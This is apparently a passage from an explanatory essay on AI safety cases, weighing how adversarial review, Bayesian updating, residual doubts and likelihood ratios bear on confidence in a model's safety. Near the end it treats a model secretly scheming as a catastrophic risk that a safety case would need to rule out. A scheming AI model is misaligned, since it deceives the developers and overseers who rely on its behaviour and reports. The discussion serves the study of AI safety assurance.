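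They compare the developer and the challengers to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose biases pull in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. An outside review of one missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and a participant said this was partly because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. But the biases cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong, and an AI developer usually has far more staff, computing power and access to the model than its challengers.

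Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving defeaters should raise confidence or merely restore it. Bayes' rule suggests an answer. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an argument contains a serious flaw, and reviewers would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to $0.06/0.86$, or 7 per cent. If they would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 15 per cent. A clean review therefore raises confidence above where it started, and raises it more when the reviewers are better at finding flaws. But refuting an objection that somebody has already raised may only reverse the drop in confidence that the objection caused.

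Some doubts remain after every review. Bloomfield and Rushby call these residual doubts and sort them by risk, which is how likely they are to matter and how bad the result would be. A *significant* doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold, so the developer must treat it as a defeater and deal with it. *Negligible* doubts don't matter even in quantity. *Minor* doubts are individually below the threshold but could exceed it together, and they are *manageable* if their number and total severity stay low enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable when a hundred are not. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of hiding a real fault, the chance of at least one fault would be about 1 per cent with ten warnings and 9.5 per cent with a hundred.

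This procedure does not work for risks like the one in the cyber example. To accept a residual doubt about detecting novel attacks, somebody has to estimate the likelihood and harm of attacks that nobody has described. Barrett and colleagues could suggest only that developers put more weight on resilience, so that society can absorb an attack nobody foresaw.

### How well does the evidence discriminate?

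A developer can also report the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim over its negation. The ratio can show that a test was weak even when the final probability is high. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network for tested software, a pass leaves 99.49 per cent confidence that the software is correct, but correct software is only three times as likely to pass as incorrect software. The network's inputs already made the software 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, so the tests added about one percentage point.

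A reviewer who doesn't share the developer's starting probability can apply the ratio to her own. If she began at 50 per cent, a pass should bring her to 75 per cent, not 99. The ratio still depends on judgements, such as how often a faulty test oracle would approve faulty software, but it helps the developer and reviewer focus their argument on the test.

Barrett and colleagues suggest giving executives who decide on a release a chart that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the extent of expert agreement and the numerical confidence side by side. In their illustration, the first three can be good while the confidence is low. They think an executive who saw this would rightly ask why, which she couldn't do if the developer had left the number out.

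### Would better numbers rescue AI safety cases?

If Feakins and colleagues are right that AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model, the dispute over numbers starts too late in the process. They fault the cyber template for presenting evidence for its claim about novel attacks (the claim Barrett and colleagues expanded) without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at another.

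On this view, a developer can use a probability estimated only after training to decide whether to release a model, but not to work out how to build a safer one. Barrett and colleagues largely agree, and want the safety case and the system to develop together. The comparison with traditional engineering has limits, because an aircraft designer can usually explain how a design choice reduces a hazard, whereas AI developers often can't say how a change in training will affect a model's behavior until they test it. An AI safety case written from the start of development would contain better reasons, but would still depend heavily on tests and the assumptions behind them.

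A harsher criticism is that companies are unlikely to produce a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts if they build it within a few years. Such a case would have to show that even the most capable governments couldn't steal the model, and that the model wasn't scheming. Suppose unusually favourable evidence had reduced the probability of scheming to 3 per cent, and the limit for catastrophic risk was 0.25 per cent. The developer would still need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12, from a source that didn't share the weaknesses of the earlier evidence. Competition would also discourage any company from waiting years to find it.

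The figures in this argument are guesses, and companies have proved more willing to stop than you might expect from it. In September 2026, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the argument concerns pauses of many years.

If the argument is right, it strengthens the case for stating probabilities. A company that can't show that the risk is below 0.25 per cent may go ahead anyway, and regulators and the public would then want to know whether its own assessors put the risk at 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Work that can only support a "safe" verdict would be of little use to them. Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of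 a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.
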